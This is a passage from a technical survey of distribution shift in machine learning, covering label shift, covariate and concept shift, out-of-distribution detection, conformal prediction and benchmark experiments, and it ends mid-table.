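Suppose the clinic also takes X-rays, and that 90% of the sick and 5% of the healthy have a shadow on the lung. A cold does not change these rates, so 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 13.5% of patients have a shadow. If q is the proportion of patients who are sick, solving 0.9q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.135 gives the correct value of 10%.

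The clinic must know that the X-ray is the stable feature. Suppose that cough and shadow are independent among the sick and among the healthy. In the cold scenario, 53% of patients then have a cough, 13.5% have a shadow and 9.45% have both. An epidemic of a milder variant would give the same three figures if 55% of patients were sick, the old coughing rates still held, and only 20% of the sick had a shadow. The disease rates in the two scenarios are very different, but the clinic cannot distinguish the scenarios using unlabelled records of cough and shadow.

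Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2020) note that a constant feature always satisfies generalized label shift, so the assumption is useful only for a feature that predicts the label. When the assumption holds, the training and test errors of any classifier that uses only g(x) add up to at most 2B, where B is the classifier's highest error rate on any one training class. For the rule "coughers are sick" in the outbreak, B is 20% and the two errors add up to 40%, the maximum the bound allows.

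To look for a suitable feature, Tachet des Combes and colleagues weight each training class by its estimated w_j and then align the weighted training features with the test features. Alignment is necessary but not sufficient, since a perfect alignment reversed every label in the interval example from the previous section. They prove that alignment is sufficient if each class occupies its own region of the feature space, and the same region in training and at test. Checking that the regions are the same requires test labels.

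In their experiments, weighting improved DANN, the alignment method described earlier, on all 100 artificial digit tasks, by an average of 6.55 percentage points. On the standard digit datasets, it raised accuracy from 93.15% to 94.90%, and the gain grew to 9.3 points when they removed 70% of the training examples from half of the classes. They report the best test accuracy reached at any point in training, but a developer without test labels could not identify that point. The accuracies are therefore probably optimistic, though the comparison between methods is still informative.

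### A label shift followed by a covariate shift

Under a factorizable joint shift, such as an outbreak followed by extra visits from coughers, the change has the form

p_test(x, y) = p_train(x, y) · h(x) · g(y)

For two classes, this means the odds of disease change by the same factor r for every input. The cold violates this assumption because it multiplies the odds by 0.4 for coughers and by 1.6 for everyone else.

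Even when the assumption holds, unlabelled inputs do not determine r. Suppose again that half of the patients cough.

| Factor r | Coughers who are sick | Others who are sick | All patients who are sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure covariate shift) | 31% | 3% | 17% |
| 3 | 57% | 8% | 32% |
| 9 (pure label shift) | 80% | 20% | 50% |

For every r, some choice of h makes exactly half of the patients cough, so all three rows fit the data equally well. Tasche narrows the choice by requiring h to average 1 within each training class, which means that the covariate shift leaves the label frequencies unchanged. The expectation-maximisation method above can then look for a solution. In the clinic, the requirement gives

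0.8 h(cough) + 0.2 h(no cough) = 1

0.2 h(cough) + 0.8 h(no cough) = 1

Both values of h must be 1, which leaves only the label shift and its 50%. The constraint therefore gives a definite answer, but it rules out the case where an outbreak is followed by extra visits from people with coughs, because those visits raise the share of sick patients.

Outside information works better here. If a survey finds that 32% of patients are sick, r must be about 3. Tasche proved in earlier work that, with two labels, the input distribution and the label frequencies together determine the whole shift.

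Tasche also connects this assumption to generalized label shift, which is always factorizable if the stable feature keeps all the input's information about the label. Tasche therefore suggests that developers might skip the search for a feature and apply expectation-maximisation directly. This does not help with the cold, because cough still carries information that the X-ray lacks.

### A shift in a few recorded features

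Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, allow the labels and up to m of the d input features to change together in any way. Writing x_I for the features that shift and x_rest for the others, they define sparse joint shift as

p_test(x_rest | x_I, y) = p_train(x_rest | x_I, y)

Their example is a model that predicts which customers will leave a company. Two years later, more customers leave in some states and fewer in others, but customers with the same state and outcome look the same as before. When m = 0, the definition reduces to label shift.

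The cold fits this definition if cough is the feature that shifts, and the milder variant fits it if the X-ray is, so a clinic that records only those two features cannot identify the shift. Chen and colleagues prove that the test distribution is identifiable if the remaining features still distinguish the classes after removing those that shifted and any other m features that could have shifted instead, which requires more than 2m features.

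A third feature solves the clinic's problem. Suppose a blood test is still positive for 70% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. If the cold explains the shift, 16% of patients should test positive, compared with 43% if the milder variant does. The clinic can tell which explanation is right by comparing these figures with the share it observes, provided that only one feature has shifted.

SEES tries to weight the training examples so that their inputs match the test inputs. Each weight can depend only on the example's label and a few of its features. The version for discrete features tries every set of m features and solves a linear regression for each set. The version for continuous features solves a single optimisation problem with a penalty on the number of features used. The model's weighted error on the training data then estimates its test error.

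Chen and colleagues first simulated a shift in COVID-19 test records. In the training data, 40% of tests were positive among both young and old. After the shift, the share rose to 50% among the young and 80% among the old, and the model's accuracy fell by 15.5 percentage points. Using SEES, they identified age as the shifted feature and estimated a fall of 16.7 points. The estimate was 26.3 points with the confusion-matrix method of Lipton and colleagues, and 1.6 with a method for covariate shift.

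They also used three datasets with natural shifts between US states or between years. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Shift between | SEES, continuous | SEES, discrete | Label-shift method | Covariate-shift method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | States | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income | States | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
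| Insurance | Years | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

The continuous version had the smallest error on all three, but the discrete version did slightly worse than the label-shift method on the insurance data. These results are better evidence than the COVID-19 simulation, because nobody built the natural shifts to satisfy the assumption. They show that the assumption can be a useful approximation for tables with a modest number of meaningful columns. It is harder to apply to photographs, because a change of camera or lighting alters most pixels.

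### Three independent signs of the same label

None of the methods so far works if every feature changes its relation to the label. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, give up the comparison with training data almost entirely. They assume that each test input splits into three parts, or views, that are independent of one another within each class:

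p_test(x₁, x₂, x₃ | y) = p_test(x₁|y) p_test(x₂|y) p_test(x₃|y)

The label frequencies, the inputs and even the best predictor may have changed. The model's loss must also be a sum of one term for each view, plus a term that does not depend on the label.

The idea is that independent signs of a disease can agree more often than chance only because they respond to the disease. Suppose that each of three tests is equally accurate for sick and healthy patients, and let e_i be twice the accuracy of test i, minus 1. If tests 1 and 2 agree on a share a₁₂ of patients, then 2a₁₂ − 1 = e₁e₂, and likewise for the other pairs. Therefore

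e₁² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

If the three pairs of tests agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of patients, e₁² is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so test 1 is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the other two tests, and it uses no diagnoses. Two tests would not be enough, because many pairs of accuracies produce the same rate of agreement. Steinhardt and Liang extend the idea to any number of classes and to continuous losses by using averages of products of the three views' scores.

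An e₁ of −0.8 fits equally well. It would mean that the tests are 10%, 20% and 30% accurate, or that "sick" and "healthy" have swapped meanings. The method recovers the classes but not their names, so the developer must assume that the model still matches the right names on average.

A cold that causes both cough and fever breaks the independence assumption. The two symptoms then occur together in people who have a cold but not the disease, and the method treats this as evidence of the disease. Steinhardt and Liang's method can allow for a hidden group such as people with only a cold, but each view must then be able to distinguish people with the disease, people with only a cold, and people with neither, which a yes-or-no symptom cannot do.

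Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on handwritten digits. They built each image from three pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each, so that the image had three independent views. They trained a model on 10,000 images and darkened the test images by increasing amounts. The estimated loss stayed close to the true loss throughout. Retraining the model with the method made it worse than the original under mild darkening, but under severe darkening it came close to a model trained on labelled test data. This is good evidence that the algorithm works when its assumption holds. Ordinary photographs don't have independent parts like these, and Steinhardt and Liang leave open how much dependence the method can tolerate.

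### A new class among known ones

Garg and colleagues keep the label-shift assumption for the known classes but allow one new class with an unknown p(x|y). They call this open set label shift. The developer has unlabelled test data, which include the new class.

Suppose a clinic knows of two diseases, A and B. Spots occur in 30% of patients with A and nobody else, and a certain rash occurs in 20% of patients with B and nobody else. If 6% of patients now have spots and 10% have the rash, then 6/30 = 20% have A and 10/20 = 50% have B. The remaining 30% must have something new. This calculation works because every known class has some inputs that neither the new class nor any other known class produces, a condition Garg and colleagues call strong positivity. If the new disease also causes spots in 10% of its patients, 9% of all patients have spots, and the clinic overestimates A at 30% and underestimates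 the new disease at 20%.

The condition called separability is also sufficient. It requires that the new class share no possible inputs with the known classes, and that the known classes have linearly independent input distributions.

A weaker condition is necessary: there must be some set of inputs that the new class never produces and on which the known classes have linearly independent distributions. This condition is not sufficient, because the developer does not know which set this is. In the following example, a laboratory test has five possible results.

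| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 | Result 4 | Result 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with A | 30% | 40% | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| Patients with B | 20% | 10% | 30% | 40% | 0% |
| All patients now | 21% | 23% | 18% | 26% | 12% |

If the new disease never gives results 1 or 2, the last row implies that 50% of patients have A, 30% have B and 20% have the new disease. If it never gives results 3 or 4, then 30% have A, 50% have B and 20% have the new disease. Both answers fit the data exactly.

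For images and text, Garg and colleagues treat the inputs that a classifier most confidently assigns to a class as inputs that only that class produces. Their method, PULSE, first uses these inputs to estimate the relative frequencies of the known classes. It then resamples the training data to match and trains a second model to separate the known classes from the new one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, PULSE reached 86.1% accuracy over known and new classes together, against 70.4% for the best earlier method for this kind of problem. Its estimate of the new class's frequency was off by 0.8 percentage points. On photographs of skin diseases, it reached only 48.9% accuracy, against 41.4% for the unadapted classifier. Garg and colleagues made all these tests by splitting existing datasets at random, so the known classes looked the same in training and at test, as the theory requires.

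### Detecting a new class without examples

Out-of-distribution detection is even harder because the developer has no test data. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues ask when a detector trained only on known classes can approach the best possible error for every new class that might appear. They prove that this is impossible if known and new inputs may overlap without restriction. If the only restriction is that known and new inputs never overlap, detection with fully connected neural networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

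Digital images meet that condition, but even a ten-by-ten-pixel greyscale image has 256¹⁰⁰ possible versions, so the result guarantees little for any realistic amount of data. More usefully, Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable when new images differ clearly from the known ones in both subject and style. They conclude that developers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

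Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish two meanings of "learnable". In the weaker sense, the detector reaches any desired accuracy with enough data, but how much it needs may depend on the unknown distribution. In the stronger sense, one sample size is enough for every distribution the assumptions allow.

| Assumption about known and new inputs | Learnable in the weaker sense | Learnable in the stronger sense |
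|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the known inputs lie in a region of limited width |
| They do not overlap, and either the known or the new inputs have a smooth density | Yes | Yes, with the same condition |
| They do not overlap, and the known inputs fill a convex region | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
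| As in the previous row, and the known inputs have a density | Yes | No, even in a region of limited width |

The result in the first row disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. For the second row, a simple algorithm accepts an input if it lies within τ of some training example and rejects it otherwise. Because of the gap, this rule never accepts an input from a new class, and it rejects fewer inputs from known classes as the training examples fill their region.

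The region can take a very long time to fill in high dimensions. Covering a ball ten times as wide as the gap takes at least 5ⁿ neighbourhoods of radius τ in n dimensions, or 25 in two dimensions and about 95 trillion in twenty. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do better than the theory implies because real data and benchmarks have helpful structure.

### Prediction sets that allow for some concept shift

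A developer who doubts all of these assumptions can have the model output a set of possible labels instead of a single one. Conformal prediction chooses the sets using labelled examples held out of training. It scores how badly the model's prediction fits each example's true label, finds the threshold that 90% of these scores do not exceed, and gives each new input every label whose score is at or below that threshold. If the new data come from the same distribution as the held-out examples, about 90% of the sets contain the right label.

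Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not All Distributional Shifts Are Equal*, adapt the method to a joint shift. They reweight the labelled examples to correct for the covariate shift, then enlarge the prediction sets to allow for the worst concept shift of a given size.

In a simple version for the clinic, the set "healthy" is right for 90% of patients before any change. When half of the patients cough, reweighting puts its coverage at 83%, so coughers must get the set "sick or healthy" to keep coverage at 90% or more. If everyone else still gets "healthy", coverage rises to 98.6%. If the concept shift then moves up to ρ of the probability from one diagnosis to the other, averaged over patients, coverage can fall by at most ρ. These sets therefore still guarantee 90% for any ρ up to 8.6 percentage points. For a larger ρ, the clinic has to answer "sick or healthy" for everyone.

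The developer cannot determine ρ from unlabelled data, because it is zero if the clinic invited people with coughs and 33 points if the disease spread. They have to choose it from past shifts or a small labelled sample. The guarantee can also be more cautious than necessary. In the outbreak, sets chosen for a ρ of 8.6 points instead of 33 would still have contained the right diagnosis for 90% of patients, but half of the patients would have learned nothing from them.

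## Laboratory experiments that impose each shift separately and together

The corrections in the previous section rest on assumptions that unlabelled data cannot confirm. In a laboratory, experimenters build the training and test distributions themselves, so they know what changed between them. They usually start with a feature that is irrelevant to the right answer, such as the colour of a handwritten digit, and then control how common each colour is, how strongly colour correlates with the label, or both.

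### Splitting an image into relevant and irrelevant features

Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, set out this design most explicitly. Write r for the features that determine the label and s for an irrelevant feature. They assume that r keeps its relation to the label, that r and s are independent within each class, and that the label frequencies stay the same. The joint distribution is then

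p(r, s, y) = p(r, y) · p(s) · p(y|s) / p(y)

and only p(s) and p(y|s) are free to change. They call a change in p(s) a marginal shift, a change in p(y|s) a conditional shift, and a change in both a joint shift. In the terms used so far, these are a covariate shift, a concept shift and a joint shift in s.

The qualifier "in s" is needed because these experiments don't change what the labels mean. For the whole image, the formula implies that p(y|r, s) is proportional to p(y|r) p(y|s) / p(y). If men and women are equally common, a face alone makes "man" 90% likely, and 90% of black-haired people in training are men, then the face and hair together give odds of 9 × 9 = 81 to 1 that the person is a man. If only 10% of black-haired people at test time are men, the odds for the same photograph fall to 9 × 1/9 = 1, or even odds. But if the face alone settles the question, hair colour adds nothing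 and p(y|x) for the whole photograph stays fixed, so a model fails only because it relied on the hair.

The distribution of whole images also changes in every condition. If the training images show dark-haired men and fair-haired women, and the test images show fair-haired men and dark-haired women, each hair colour is as common as before, but every test image shows a new combination. The experiments therefore separate covariate shift from concept shift for one feature, not for the whole image.

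### Accuracy on faces and digits

For faces, Hu and colleagues used 9,600 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The label was gender and the irrelevant feature was hair colour. Each combination of gender and black, blond, brown or grey hair had 1,200 images. They changed only the frequency of hair colours by training on black and blond hair and testing on brown and grey. To change only the link between hair colour and gender, they kept the colours equally common but altered which gender went with which colour.

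For digits, Hu and colleagues used a version of Colored MNIST, which adds colour to a standard set of handwritten digits. The original Colored MNIST has red and green digits in two classes, and the link between colour and class differs between training and test. Their version keeps all ten digits as labels and uses red, yellow, green and blue. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over six networks for faces and five for digits. "Familiar" means held-out images from the training distribution.

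| What changed about the colour | Faces, familiar | Faces, shifted | Digits, familiar | Digits, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its frequency | 97.9 | 87.8 | 93.9 | 37.9 |
| Its link to the label | 99.1 | 28.3 | 97.6 | 0.3 |
| Both | 97.0 | 67.7 | 96.7 | 20.9 |

The networks were most accurate on familiar images in the condition where they later did worst, because a colour that goes with the label makes those images easier to classify.

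Breaking the link pushed the networks' accuracy below chance, which is 50% for gender and 10% for digits. A network that simply couldn't classify the new images would score near chance. One that has learned to rely on colour does worse, because the colour now indicates the wrong answer. With ten digits and four colours, a colour can rule out most digits, though it can't identify a single one. If each digit appears at test time only in colours that belonged to other digits in training, the right answer is always among those ruled out.

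Networks pick up such a spurious feature very early. Hu and colleagues followed ResNet18, a standard image network, through its first 1,000 training steps. When colour was linked to the label, accuracy soon reached 95% on familiar data but only about 20% on shifted data. Accuracy on the shifted data later recovered slightly but stayed below 50%. When only the frequency of colours differed, the gap was small and opened later in training.

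### Why the joint condition looked easier

The networks did much better when both things changed than when only the link did, for faces and for digits. Hu and colleagues state that their two separate shifts were extreme and their joint shift was less so, so this result does not show that a joint shift is easier. In their example of a joint shift, the training photographs of cats and dogs cover only some of the backgrounds, and the backgrounds only partly match the animals.

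A looser link can remove most of the loss in accuracy. When Hu and colleagues varied the strength of each shift, accuracy fell almost in a straight line as the colour frequencies moved apart. Changing the link had little effect at first, but accuracy dropped sharply at the extreme settings. The link in their joint condition may not have been extreme enough to cause that drop.

Mixing can have the same effect. If half of the faces in a test set had hair colours with a reversed link and half had new colours, the networks would score about 58%, assuming the accuracies in the table carried over. That is halfway between 28% and 88%, though neither half would have become easier.

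A fair comparison would hold the change in the link fixed and then add the change in frequency. It would also need a milder change in the link than the one for digits, which left accuracy at 0.3%, so low that a second shift could hardly reduce it further.

### Choosing between models

Developers often deploy the model that performs best on familiar data, but Hu and colleagues found that this can pick the wrong model. In the condition that changed only the link, VGG11 had the lowest accuracy of the six face networks on familiar faces but the second-highest on shifted ones. DenseNet121 had the highest accuracy on familiar faces and the second-lowest on shifted ones.

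They conclude that the two rankings barely match under either shift alone but almost match under both together. Their figures support this less well for the change in frequency, where DenseNet121 rose from fifth place to second but the other five networks kept their relative order. In the condition with unrelated rankings, accuracy on familiar data ranged only from 98.7% to 99.8%, so small random differences could have decided much of the order. This is still a problem for developers, who would have to choose between models based on such small differences.

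Earlier studies found that models that are more accurate on familiar data also do better on shifted data. Hu and colleagues suggest that those studies used small shifts, which would fit the near-agreement they found under their own milder joint shift.

### Irrelevant features that carry no information

Accuracy also fell when colour had no link to the label, which is harder to explain. To isolate this effect, Hu and colleagues made four copies of the same digits, each in a different colour, then trained on one copy and tested on the others. Since every training digit had the same colour, colour could not help to tell them apart. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, on the three colours not used in training, calculated from their results.

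| Training colour | ResNet18, 1,000 digits | ResNet18, full set | Small network, 1,000 digits | Small network, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 16 | 73 | 57 | 73 |
| Yellow | 35 | 51 | 64 | 83 |
| Green | 16 | 70 | 78 | 44 |
| Blue | 18 | 48 | 81 | 73 |

Accuracy on the training colour was above 90% in every case. Hu and colleagues conclude that more data reduces the effect and that a larger network increases it, but each conclusion holds for only some cells of the table. More data always helped ResNet18, but it made the small network worse when the digits were green or blue. The small network did much better than ResNet18 after training on 1,000 digits, but on the full set the two networks tied for red and ResNet18 did better for green.

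Hu and colleagues attribute the effect to gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, which approaches the best solution very slowly and may leave the network still using irrelevant features, but their experiment doesn't test this. A simpler explanation is the two-worlds problem. Red training digits provide no evidence against a rule that works only for red digits, so how the network handles blue digits depends on its design and random starting point.

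Datasets often have no record of the irrelevant features. For such cases, Hu and colleagues suggest grouping the images of each class by the features an existing network extracts from them, then training on one group and testing on the rest. On coloured digits, ResNet18's accuracy on the other groups ranged from 35% to 94%. However, the groups also differed in size, so some of the worst results may be due to a shortage of training data.

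### Measuring the two shifts

If strength matters this much, an experimenter needs a way to measure it. Ye, Li and colleagues, in *OoD-Bench*, define one measure for irrelevant features that are new and another for irrelevant features whose link to the label has changed. Let S contain the values of s that occur in only one of the two distributions, and let T contain those that occur in both but with a different p(y|s). Then

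diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |p_train(s) − p_test(s)| ds

correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √[p_train(s) p_test(s)] · Σ_y |p_train(y|s) − p_test(y|s)| ds

Diversity shift and correlation shift both range from 0 to 1. The square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either distribution. Diversity shift measures support mismatch in the irrelevant features, and correlation shift measures concept shift in them. Neither captures a feature becoming more common while its link to the label stays the same, so together they do not cover every covariate shift.

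Suppose that half of the training digits are red and half are green, and that each colour always goes with one class. If the colours swap classes at test time, the correlation shift is 1. Now suppose that 40% of the test digits are blue and the rest are equally red and green. The diversity shift rises from 0 to 0.2, but the correlation shift falls to 0.77, even though the classes for red and green are still fully swapped. Ye and colleagues found this trade-off in their estimates when they added varying amounts of blue to coloured digits. "Equal strength" therefore depends on the measure, and matching the change in p(y|s) would produce a different test set from matching the correlation shift.

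To estimate the measures for real images, Ye and colleagues train a network to tell training images from test images, given each image and its label. They then estimate how densely each set fills the network's feature space. The table shows some of the estimates from *OoD-Bench* (2021).

| Dataset | What differs between training and test | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Visual style | 0.81 | 0.00 |
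| Office-Home | Visual style | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | Location of wildlife cameras | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | Visual style | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Coloured digits | Link between colour and digit class | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| CelebA | Link between gender and hair colour | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| NICO | Link between surroundings and object | 0.11 | 0.24 |

Almost every dataset has one shift with little or none of the other. NICO comes closest to having both, but its diversity shift is small. Researchers who tested a method on these datasets therefore learned how it handles one shift or the other, but very little about how it handles both together.

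The estimates are rough. For a set of hospital tissue images, the estimated diversity shift was 1.07 ± 0.80, although the true value can't exceed 1. On one split of PACS, a different network gave 2.68. The estimates are good enough to show which shift dominates a dataset, but probably not to match two shifts precisely.

The CelebA row also shows how much the strength of a shift matters. Ye and colleagues used hair colour as the label and gender as the irrelevant feature, the reverse of Hu and colleagues' arrangement. Between 4% and 8% of their training images went against the link between hair colour and gender, and the test images had no such link. Ordinary training reached 87% accuracy, compared with the 28% that Hu and colleagues report on the same photographs. The two set-ups also differ in other ways, such as how the researchers chose the final model.

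### Which training methods helped with which shift

Ye and colleagues compared ordinary training with 15 methods designed for out-of-distribution generalisation. They used four datasets dominated by diversity shift (PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and the tissue images) and three dominated by correlation shift. The table shows a selection of the results, as accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Average on the four diversity-shift datasets | Coloured digits | CelebA | NICO |
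|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.5 | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 |
| RSC | 71.1 | 28.6 | 85.9 | 74.3 |
| MMD | 69.7 | 50.7 | 86.0 | 68.9 |
| SagNet | 70.4 | 30.5 | 85.8 | 69.8 |
| VREx | 70.0 | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 |
| GroupDRO | 68.9 | 32.5 | 87.5 | 71.0 |
| IRM | 70.3 | 60.2 | 85.4 | 73.3 |

RSC suppresses the features that a network relies on most, so that it must learn others. MMD aligns feature distributions, and SagNet is designed to keep visual style from affecting predictions. VREx penalises differences in loss between training environments, while GroupDRO gives more weight to the groups with the largest losses. IRM searches for features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment.

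For each dataset, Ye and colleagues gave a method a point if it beat ordinary training by more than ordinary training's standard error, and took a point away if it fell short by more than that. RSC, MMD and SagNet came out ahead on diversity shift, and VREx and GroupDRO on correlation shift. No method came out ahead on both.

The pattern is suggestive, but the scores exaggerate it. On PACS, the standard error rounds to 0.0, so SagNet gained a point for reaching 81.6% when ordinary training reached 81.5%. MMD has a positive score on diversity shift even though its average accuracy is lower than that of ordinary training, because a loss of more than four percentage points on Terra Incognita pulled the average down. VREx and GroupDRO lead on correlation shift only because of their results on coloured digits.

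IRM's 60% on coloured digits is a large gain, but Ye and colleagues chose the settings for that dataset using labelled images from the test distribution, which a developer without such labels could not do. On CelebA, where they also used test labels, IRM did worse than ordinary training. It is therefore unclear whether any method can handle both a strong diversity shift and a strong correlation shift, even when the two occur separately.

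### Augmentation, pretraining and the choice of feature

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, ran a larger comparison and included simpler remedies. They trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six image datasets, and imposed one shift at a time:

- a spurious correlation, which changes p(y|s);
- "low-data drift", where some values of s are rare in training but common at test time;
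- "unseen data shift", where some values of s never occur in training.

No method was best throughout. Learned augmentation was the most consistent method for spurious correlations. It uses a second network to redraw each training image with a different value of s, such as another colour. This breaks the correlation directly, but the developer must know which feature to redraw and have labels for it. Pretraining, in which the network first learns from a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, did best for low-data drift. Pretraining and standard augmentation, such as random cropping, did best on unseen values. Specialised domain-generalisation methods rarely did much better than standard augmentation.

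Whether a remedy helps depends on the feature. Randomly changing colours was essential on two datasets of simple objects but harmful on stained tissue, where colour carries medical information. The choice of label can matter even more. When Wiles and colleagues tested how well networks recognised shapes in unseen colours, the methods differed widely, but every method was almost perfect at recognising the colour of unseen shapes. The shift had the same form in both tasks, but networks ignore shape more easily than they ignore colour.

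Wiles and colleagues describe their shifts as building blocks and point out that changes in p(s) and p(y|s) together can describe any shift in a pair of variables, but they did not combine the shifts in their experiments.

### Separate splits for graphs and molecules

Benchmarks for other kinds of data also test the two shifts separately. *GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022) covers graphs, which represent objects and the connections between them, such as atoms and chemical bonds. For each of 17 features across 11 datasets, it provides one split with covariate shift, one with concept shift and one with no shift. None of the 51 splits combines the two shifts. Methods showed different patterns of performance under the two shifts, so testing a method under one did not show how it would perform under the other.

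Pure shifts are difficult to find in real graphs. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) argues that *GOOD*'s splits work properly only on synthetic graphs or with artificial features added. Controlling the shifts this way allows a clean comparison, but makes them less like the shifts a deployed model would meet.

*Towards out-of-distribution generalizable predictions of chemical kinetic properties* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines both shifts for chemical reactions by grouping the inputs. A group might contain all reactions with the same total number of atoms. A covariate shift changes how common each group is, and a concept shift changes the distribution of the answer within a group. As with hair colour, a concept shift defined this way can occur without any change in the underlying rule. If different reactions with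 20 atoms appear at test time, the answers for the 20-atom group change while the chemistry stays the same.

A change in temperature can be a covariate shift or a concept shift, depending on what the developer records. Wang and colleagues use the Arrhenius equation, k = A exp(−E/RT), which relates the reaction rate k to the energy barrier E and the temperature T. For a barrier of 50 kilojoules per mole, heating a reaction from 300 to 310 kelvin nearly doubles its rate. This is a covariate shift if temperature is one of the model's inputs, as it is in their benchmark. If nobody recorded the temperature, the same molecules would now have a different rate with no change in the inputs, which is a concept shift.

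### Combining shifts on different features

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, come closest to making the missing comparison. They tested the three shifts from Wiles and colleagues alone and in every combination, on five datasets with several labelled features. Each shift in a combination affects a different feature. In drawings of simple shapes, for example, object colour might be linked to shape while one background colour never appears in training. When the training data contained a spurious link, they let 1% of the images go against it. In the test data, they made every combination of features equally common.

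They compared 26 methods and trained over 100,000 models, including on three further datasets with natural shifts. Accuracy usually fell as they added shifts, and rare values combined with unseen values lowered it more than either did alone. But spurious correlations lowered accuracy more than any other shift, including the combination of rare and unseen values, and adding a second shift to a spurious correlation lowered it little further.

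This fits what Hu and colleagues found about early training. A network that classifies by object colour ignores the background, so a new background has little effect. Its accuracy is also near chance once colour and shape are unrelated, so it can't fall much further. The earlier error bounds allow for a worst case in which both shifts reduce a model's accuracy, but the typical network in this experiment lost accuracy mainly because of the spurious correlation.

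Jeon and colleagues improved on Hu and colleagues by building the shifts with the same rules in the single and combined conditions, but they did not measure how strong each shift was. They could properly equalise training-set sizes only for the drawn shapes (about 1,090 training images) and CelebA (about 225). They also applied the shifts to different features, so the experiment does not cover a single feature that both takes new values and changes its link to the label.

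Jeon and colleagues also report that a method that helps with one shift tends to help with the others, which seems to contradict Ye and colleagues. The results probably differ because the two studies compared different methods. Much of the benefit that Jeon and colleagues found came from augmentation and pretraining. Pretraining on ImageNet raised ResNet18's average across all conditions on the five datasets from 62% to 82%. Ye and colleagues mostly started from pretrained networks and tested whether a specialised method improved them further.

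### Large pretrained models

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to cross the two shifts at matched strength on large pretrained models. Jeon and colleagues tested CLIP, GPT-4o and other models that process both images and text, but on the five controlled datasets they only asked these models to classify the test images without further training. The models never saw the training sets that contained the shifts, so their accuracy, which averaged 82%, is the same in every condition. LLaVA-1.5 identified between 49% and 86% of the drawn shapes, depending on the wording of the prompt. Jeon and colleagues also trained three of the models further on the datasets with natural shifts, and LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on wildlife photographs rose from 5% to 91%, but those datasets do not separate one shift from another.

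Other recent tests of such models do not vary the two shifts separately. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collects 124 spurious patterns that mislead large vision-language models when they answer questions about images. Training on synthetic examples improved the models' answers on patterns they had not seen, but every pattern is a broken link of the kind in coloured digits. In *OODBench* (2026), ten leading vision-language models all did significantly worse on the harder out-of-distribution images than on familiar ones. Several scored between 35% and 49%, below the 50% expected from guessing. These scores suggest that misleading cues played a part, but the benchmark doesn't separate the effects of new inputs from those of changed links.

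Majumdar (2025), in *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, trains a network to produce features in which a shift detector can find no change over the course of data collection. Majumdar tests the method on concept shift in numerical experiments and on covariate shift with a simulated robot whose surroundings change colour, but not on both shifts together.

*How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (2022) resampled realistic hospital and satellite images to set the correlation between their source and the label at 0, 0.5 or 1. Networks that had first learned from unlabelled images held up better at the extreme setting than those trained only with labels. For tabular data, *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) constructed pairs of datasets with no shift, a covariate shift, a concept shift or both, and recorded how much of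 the data each concept shift affected. This is nearly the design needed for a matched comparison, but the paper used it to test measures of shift and did not report how much accuracy a predictor loses in each condition.

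## Measurements of shifts between real places and times

Between two American states, or between one school year and the next, the inputs and their relation to the labels usually change together, and no experimenter controls the size of either change. With labelled data from both places or times, researchers can still estimate how much of a model's lost accuracy comes from each change.

### Splitting a drop in accuracy

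*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a model that uses census data to predict whether a person has a job. It is right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where its training data came from, but only 61% in Maryland. The paper's method, DISDE, compares the model's errors in the two states on the kinds of people common in both.

Let R_train(x) be the model's error rate on input x under the old relation between inputs and labels, and R_test(x) its error rate under the new one. The comparison uses a shared distribution of inputs,

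s(x) ∝ p_train(x) p_test(x) / [p_train(x) + p_test(x)]

which is large only where both distributions are. Writing E_s for an average over s, and E_train and E_test for averages over the training and test inputs, the rise in error is the sum of three parts:

(E_s R_train − E_train R_train) + (E_s R_test − E_s R_train) + (E_test R_test − E_s R_test)

The middle part is the effect of concept shift, because the inputs stay the same and only the relation between inputs and labels changes. The first and last parts are the effect of covariate shift. The first is large if the shared inputs were already hard for the model, and the last is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

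Suppose a model predicts employment from age group alone.

| Age group | Share in training | Share at test | Share in s | Error in training | Error at test |
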